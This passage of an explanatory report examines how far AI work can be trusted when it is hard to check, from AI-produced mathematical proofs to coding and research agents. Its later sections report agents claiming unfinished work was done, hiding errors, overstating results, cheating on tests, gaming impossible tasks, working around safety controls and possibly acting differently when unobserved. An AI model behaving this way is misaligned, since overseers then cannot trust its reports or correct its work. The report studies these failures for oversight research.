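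The formula from Engels and colleagues suggests a second test. The laboratory could have one copy of a model hide faults in its work and see how often another copy, helping the reviewers, finds them. If the helper has no advantage even against an equally capable model, taking smaller steps won't make the strategy work.

Both tests require known correct answers, so they can find gaps only at levels that specialists can audit. Small steps don't shorten the wait for consequences either. The laboratory could move from one-year forecasts to two-year, four-year and then eight-year ones, but after eight years it would still be waiting for the last answer.

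## Case reports: results at the edge of human knowledge

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. No expert knew the answers in advance, so the laboratory might take these successes as evidence about its 400 unchecked pieces of work. How strong that evidence is depends on how people confirmed the answers.

### What people know and what a model has seen

A question can be new to the people who ask it, new to the model, or new to both. The table gives an example of each. Several come from the more than one thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

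| | The model could have seen the answer | The model could not have seen the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The people asking know the answer | Whether there are infinitely many primes | The First Proof problems, whose authors had solved them but not published the proofs |
| The people asking do not know it | Ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved" in October 2025 | Erdős problem 1, open from 1931 until 2026 |

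The case at the bottom left began when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which is a useful literature search but not a discovery.

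In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research, with short proofs that they have never posted online. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and at least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. In the first round, OpenAI checked its own model's answers before the experts did. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the ten were probably right, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident in.

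A model can also get part of an answer from a user. If biologists described their unpublished findings about an enzyme to a model, and it then proposed how the enzyme works, you could not tell from the training data alone what the model contributed. Two mathematicians who were working on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas in its own work on the equations. OpenAI denies this.

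### Open questions that are easy to check

A task can be checkable even if no person could do it. If a model proposes two factors of a 600-digit number that nobody has factored, a computer can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this a generator–verifier gap, meaning that the answer is hard to find but easy to check.

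Epoch AI built a benchmark from open problems of this kind, with a checking program for each. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a solution counts in the headline score only after a mathematician has confirmed it too. The approach has limits:

- Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a program can't check by testing one object.
- If the object does not exist, the task has no solution. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of its problems.
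- The checking programs can be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would not reliably recognise a correct solution.

A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, avoids most of this. A model can prove either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. To get a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of problems beforehand. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting, requiring that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof in the formal language Lean.

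GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including problem 1, which asks how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ meet this condition, and Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any constant factor, some set improves on them by more than that factor. Its proof does not show how large such sets have to be.

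Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried, but two others only once in three attempts. Someone who saw only the successful attempts could not tell which problems it solved reliably. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, produced nothing.

A checking program compared each solution with a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepted them all. People still had to check that the copies matched what Erdős meant. Volunteers had already written 50 of them, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that AI had translated. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain, because Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts.

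The requirement for a formal proof also means the 3% score may understate what Astra can do. When an earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about points one unit apart, its proof was 18 pages long. The formal version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the shorter proof could cite.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, all produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The results include solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks these problems, listed 17 as solved by 29 October.

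Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof in Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs.

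Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, were changed, but at least that many had faults, since outside experts had little time to look. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some mathematicians could not judge the papers at all. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

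The manuscripts without Lean proofs are the closest thing in these cases to the laboratory's unchecked work. A bug in Lean could let a wrong proof pass the computer's check, but Epoch AI expects this to be exceedingly rare, so nearly all the wrong proofs are among these manuscripts. They also include sound proofs that were too laborious to translate into Lean, but their error rate is almost certainly at least as high as that of the release as a whole.

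A random audit could estimate what share of the roughly 216 results without Lean proofs are sound. If referees checked 50 of them and found 45 sound, the estimate would be 90%, give or take about eight points. At First Proof's rate of 30 referees for 39 submissions, the audit would need about 38 specialists. Nobody has announced one, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think validating the whole release could take years.

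### Checked proofs of the wrong thing

In other cases, the proofs had passed a computer check, but people disputed what they established. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to translate and verify it. Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, so the computer check did not verify the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

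On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the formal statement, part of about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

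A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, agrees that there is a proof but argues that it establishes too little. The official description of the prize problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory, and according to the post, OpenAI proved only the weak form. Five experts and a proof checker had approved the work, but people still disagreed about whether it answered the question.

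Competing laboratories can confirm each other's conclusions, but their agreement doesn't replace human review. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a formal proof of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Three independently written programs accepted Anthropic's version. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by independent mathematicians.

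### Problems from before and after the cutoff

Testing a model on problems from before and after its training cutoff can help measure how much it depends on having seen similar answers. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) scored models on mathematics contests soon after they took place. They found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from a 2024 contest, but the best models also did well on difficult contests held in 2025.

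Bloom's list will allow the same comparison for research problems. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October has a published cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the 68 problems had been solved. Later models may have read the solutions to the 17 solved problems. Suppose such a model solves 14 of those 17 (82%) and five of the other 51 (10%). Memory could explain the gap, but the 17 may have been solved first because they were easier. Testing an older model, with a cutoff before the solutions appeared, would help separate these explanations. If it solves six of the 17 and four of the 51, the first group is easier, and memory or greater ability has to explain only the rest of the newer model's gap.

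First Proof and Bloom's list both use problems whose answers were not in the training data. AI systems produced passing proofs for up to seven of ten First Proof problems, but Astra resolved only two of 68 on Bloom's list, so neither score is a good estimate of the other. AI systems seem to do better on problems people have already solved, even when the models have not seen the answers, probably because those problems are easier. The grading also differs, since First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs and referees can ask for revisions.

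### Which successes become known

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it considered significant. The 372 published groups are about 9% of the attempts. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. They would show which kinds of problem the model can't solve and how often it wrongly reported a problem as solved.

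Fixing a list in advance removes this bias but leaves a deeper one, because a list like Bloom's contains only conjectures that someone can state formally, and so only questions whose answers can be checked. Suppose a model attempts 2,000 open questions in mathematics and 2,000 in fields such as economics and experiment design. It solves 200 of the mathematical ones, and a computer confirms them. It also writes confident answers to all 2,000 of the others, which a computer cannot confirm. The public sees 200 confirmed successes whether 200 of those other answers are right or none are. The record includes only outcomes that somebody could observe, as it does with loans and bail.

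### New combinations and new concepts

A new result can consist of familiar parts, but models had trouble combining them in 2025. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new and fairly easy problems in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two background papers for each, and checked its answers themselves. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of them, one of which refuted the researchers' conjecture. It failed on the problem that required combining results from two papers. On the hardest problem, it proposed the intended algorithm but could not analyse it.

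GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at this kind of combination. The key step in its result on whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American attributes the success to patience in assembling existing pieces. The Yang–Mills proof also builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban pursued in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no such starting point for the second half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, and guesses that a solution is far off.

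A new proof that combines known techniques may resemble no labeled proof, even though many of its steps resemble steps in published proofs. In that case, support overlap fails for whole proofs but may still hold for steps. Dividing the work into steps also makes expansion plausible, as in the easy-to-hard experiments. This helps less with the laboratory's experiment plans, because a plan can be bad even when each step is reasonable.

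A result that needs a new concept may have no labelled neighbours, or misleading ones, as with the physicists who reasoned about light by analogy with sound and water. But expansion matters only where labels are missing. A proof checker can label a proof that uses a new idea as easily as a routine one, so in formal mathematics a laboratory could train a model directly on such work. Some of it may already exist, since Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which may be a new general tool.

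The laboratory cannot easily sort its unchecked work into these two kinds beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve a famously hard problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. For a plan that no computer can check, experts would have to make that judgment without first knowing whether the plan is right.

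## Field observation: how models behave on work that is hard to check

Mathematicians can often have a computer confirm a new result, but people who give an AI agent a large or loosely specified job usually have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did and what it skipped. The evidence on whether agents disclose skipped work comes from users' reports, developers' tests and logs, and a few cases in which experts examined an agent's work closely.

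### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In an April 2026 essay, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he described what went wrong when he used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6:

- **Stopping early.** On large jobs with vague instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where the omission was less obvious.
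- **Leaving out problems.** An agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script failed with error messages, and the agent reported that the job was done.
- **Overstating results.** Write-ups described weak or partial results as successes, and in long autonomous runs, AI reviewers often told the agent so.
- **Cheating without mentioning it.** Several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and one of them cheated. The model that merged their work did not point this out until Greenblatt asked.

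In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model presented the old functions as a compatibility benefit.

Some of these failures don't look like a lack of ability. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Another time, a model showed him a sample of a dataset whose questions gave away part of the answer, and it identified the flaw only when he asked if there were any issues. But such questions can also mislead a model, which sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one.

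He saw these faults mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, fell outside ordinary software engineering, or were hard for a program to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see them much less. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time, though he is unsure how far that figure applies elsewhere. Cheating was more common when a task was very hard and had no clean automatic score.

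Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, although Opus 4.5 sometimes confirmed that it had completed a checklist when it had not. He suspects that such behavior comes from a collection of habits from training rather than a deliberate plan. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work during training. This resembles the case of the models that learned to mislead human judges.

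It helped to have a second copy of the model review the work, but the first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it which kind of cheating to look for. Measures he designed for specific faults solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

He thinks there is about a 70% chance that these faults will be much rarer on comparable work within a year. He thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and automatic tests do not help.

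### The view from inside the companies

Greenblatt wrote the essay to dispute the belief that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. He says many people believe this, especially employees of AI companies. Those employees may mostly give models ordinary software work, on which he expects few problems, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Some people also told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

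Anthropic's published assessments are more favourable than his account, though not uniformly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the most aligned model to date on the company's automated audit of behaviour, but also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that it is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it completed a task, but less honest under pressure than recent models. If its instructions ask it to assert something it knows to be false, it more often complies when it judges the harm to be low.

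Anthropic also monitors its models' work inside the company, and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion is a single response and a long agent run contains 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.01% would mean about one run in ten includes such an event, assuming the events are independent. The reported rate excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

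Comparing models is also difficult. Greenblatt argues that misconduct is most common near the limit of what a model can do, and that this limit moves as models improve. A new model may therefore behave better than the old one on a fixed set of tasks because they have become easy for it.

In the published replies, one reader reported similar conduct in AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on open-ended goals, where agents had marked tasks in a hacking challenge as completed without doing them. Another reader thought Greenblatt was too generous, because the single aim of doing whatever training would reward could explain everything he described. A third was more worried that if developers fixed these visible faults, models might seem honest but still produce flawed solutions to hard problems, which would look good to both people and the models themselves.

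### Tasks that no honest agent can complete

Developers can measure cheating directly by giving a model a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. Nobody has to judge the work, because any attempt to pass the tests must be a cheat. Anthropic runs such tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat. Three summaries of its system cards, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, All Things How and *Reward Hacking*, give these rates:

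| Model | Attempts to cheat, by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, as 40 attempts per cell would produce. If there were 40, each 45% rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the default rates are no evidence of a difference between the models. The drop for Opus 4.7, from 45% to 12.5%, is too large to be chance.

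An instruction doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, *Reward Hacking* reports that the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% by default to 31.6% with the instruction, while the rate for Mythos Preview fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

To apply these rates to its own work, the laboratory would need to know how a model behaves on tasks that are possible but too hard for it. Suppose it gives a model 1,000 coding tasks with tests, and 50 are impossible because the tests contain mistakes. Of the 950 possible tasks, the model solves 700 honestly and cannot solve the other 250. If it cheats only on the impossible tasks, at a rate of 45%, about 22 of its 722 passes are false, or 3%. If it cheats at the same rate on all 300 tasks it cannot solve, 135 of its 835 passes are false, or 16%.

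Impossible tasks are also unusual in having tests. They show what a model does when a program scores the result and the model cannot succeed. An experiment plan has no test to cheat, and a model can hand in a poor plan that reads well.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work closer to such plans. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

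They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They began with hypotheses that resembled the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

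The study partly contradicts Greenblatt's account. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw output and all their code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them. Five times, a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

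But one of the papers did overstate its conclusion. It was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. After a few methods failed, the agent argued that the model's internal signals could not help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Greenblatt describes a similar habit, in which models that fail at a difficult task declare it impossible. It is hard to say whether this is poor judgment or a way to make failure look like a finding. Some of the study's own collaborators considered settling early on a negative result similar to reward hacking. The task also required a paper, so the agent could not simply report that it had failed.

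A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems. The sample is still only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The researchers say that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews and logs so others can check their interpretation, but held back the detailed logs for the question whose original paper is still private.

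### How often OpenAI's agents needed help

Developers also have records of ordinary use, which are much larger. OpenAI analysed the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents over six months of 2026. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody intervened at least once. An intervention could be a correction, an answer to a question or a change of mind, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent went wrong.

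OpenAI used an automatic classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 long tasks and the outcome is clear for 600. If 240 of those succeeded, 130 of them with help, the agents succeeded without help on 110. Across all 1,000 tasks, they could have succeeded without help on anywhere from 110 to 510, depending on the 400 excluded tasks. Those excluded tasks probably include much of the work that is hard to check.

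People also have limited time to intervene. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the researchers did nothing but review, they would have about two hours and 35 minutes for each eight-hour day of agent work.

### Faults that nobody records

People can report a fault only if they notice it, and they notice fewer faults in work that is hard to check. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 easy-to-check jobs and 1,000 hard-to-check ones:

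| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in which the agent conceals a fault | 50 | 300 |
| Share of these that users notice | 90% | 10% |
| Faults on record | 45 | 30 |

Concealed faults are six times as common in the hard-to-check jobs, but the company's records contain fewer of them from those jobs. If Greenblatt's reviews also missed more faults on hard-to-check work, the real difference between the two kinds of work is larger than he saw.

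Other biases work in the opposite direction. Greenblatt says that the way he uses models probably makes these faults more common and more visible. Users are also more likely to write about an agent that misled them than about one that did its job, and they may mistake an honest error for concealment. He admits that for many of his examples, it isn't clear how much is bad conduct rather than lack of ability. His hard-to-check tasks were often also long, difficult and unusual, so we cannot tell from his experience which of these properties caused the faults.

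The company could estimate how many faults it misses by having two reviewers check the same work independently. If the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If she also found half of all faults, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both reviewers to see, which is likely on the work the company most wants to know about.

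### If conduct changes with checkability

A model can be less accurate on unchecked work simply because the work is harder. Greenblatt's account raises the possibility that the model also behaves differently when a task looks hard to check, making less effort or reporting fewer of its own faults.

Suppose the student gets 280 of the laboratory's 400 unchecked pieces right and 120 wrong. If it flags 90% of the wrong pieces (108), only 12 of the 292 unflagged pieces are wrong, or 4%. If it flags 30% of them (36), 84 of the 364 unflagged pieces are wrong, or 23%. Its accuracy is 70% in both cases. A laboratory that had learned from checked work to trust unflagged pieces would be making a serious mistake in the second case.

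Reweighting the 600 checked pieces could not reveal a difference in care. If the student takes more care with patches that have tests, its record on them does not predict its work on untested ones, even when the patches match in length, language and difficulty. The expansion theorem has a similar problem, because it requires the student to treat neighbouring inputs alike. Using a more capable student would not necessarily help, since it may be better at recognising which work nobody will check.

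Random audits would still work if the laboratory chose which pieces to audit after the student had finished them. The student would have done those pieces in the same way as the rest, so the specialists would see its usual conduct as well as its accuracy.

The laboratory could also test for the effect directly by giving agents identical jobs for which it holds complete tests, telling half of them that tests will score the work and the other half that nobody will check it. If agents in the second group more often reported unfinished work as complete, the difference would measure how much agents' conduct depends on whether they expect a check. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that reviewers would grade their papers, so the study observed honesty only in agents who expected a check. The laboratory's test could have the same limitation if agents in the second group suspected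 that somebody would check their work.
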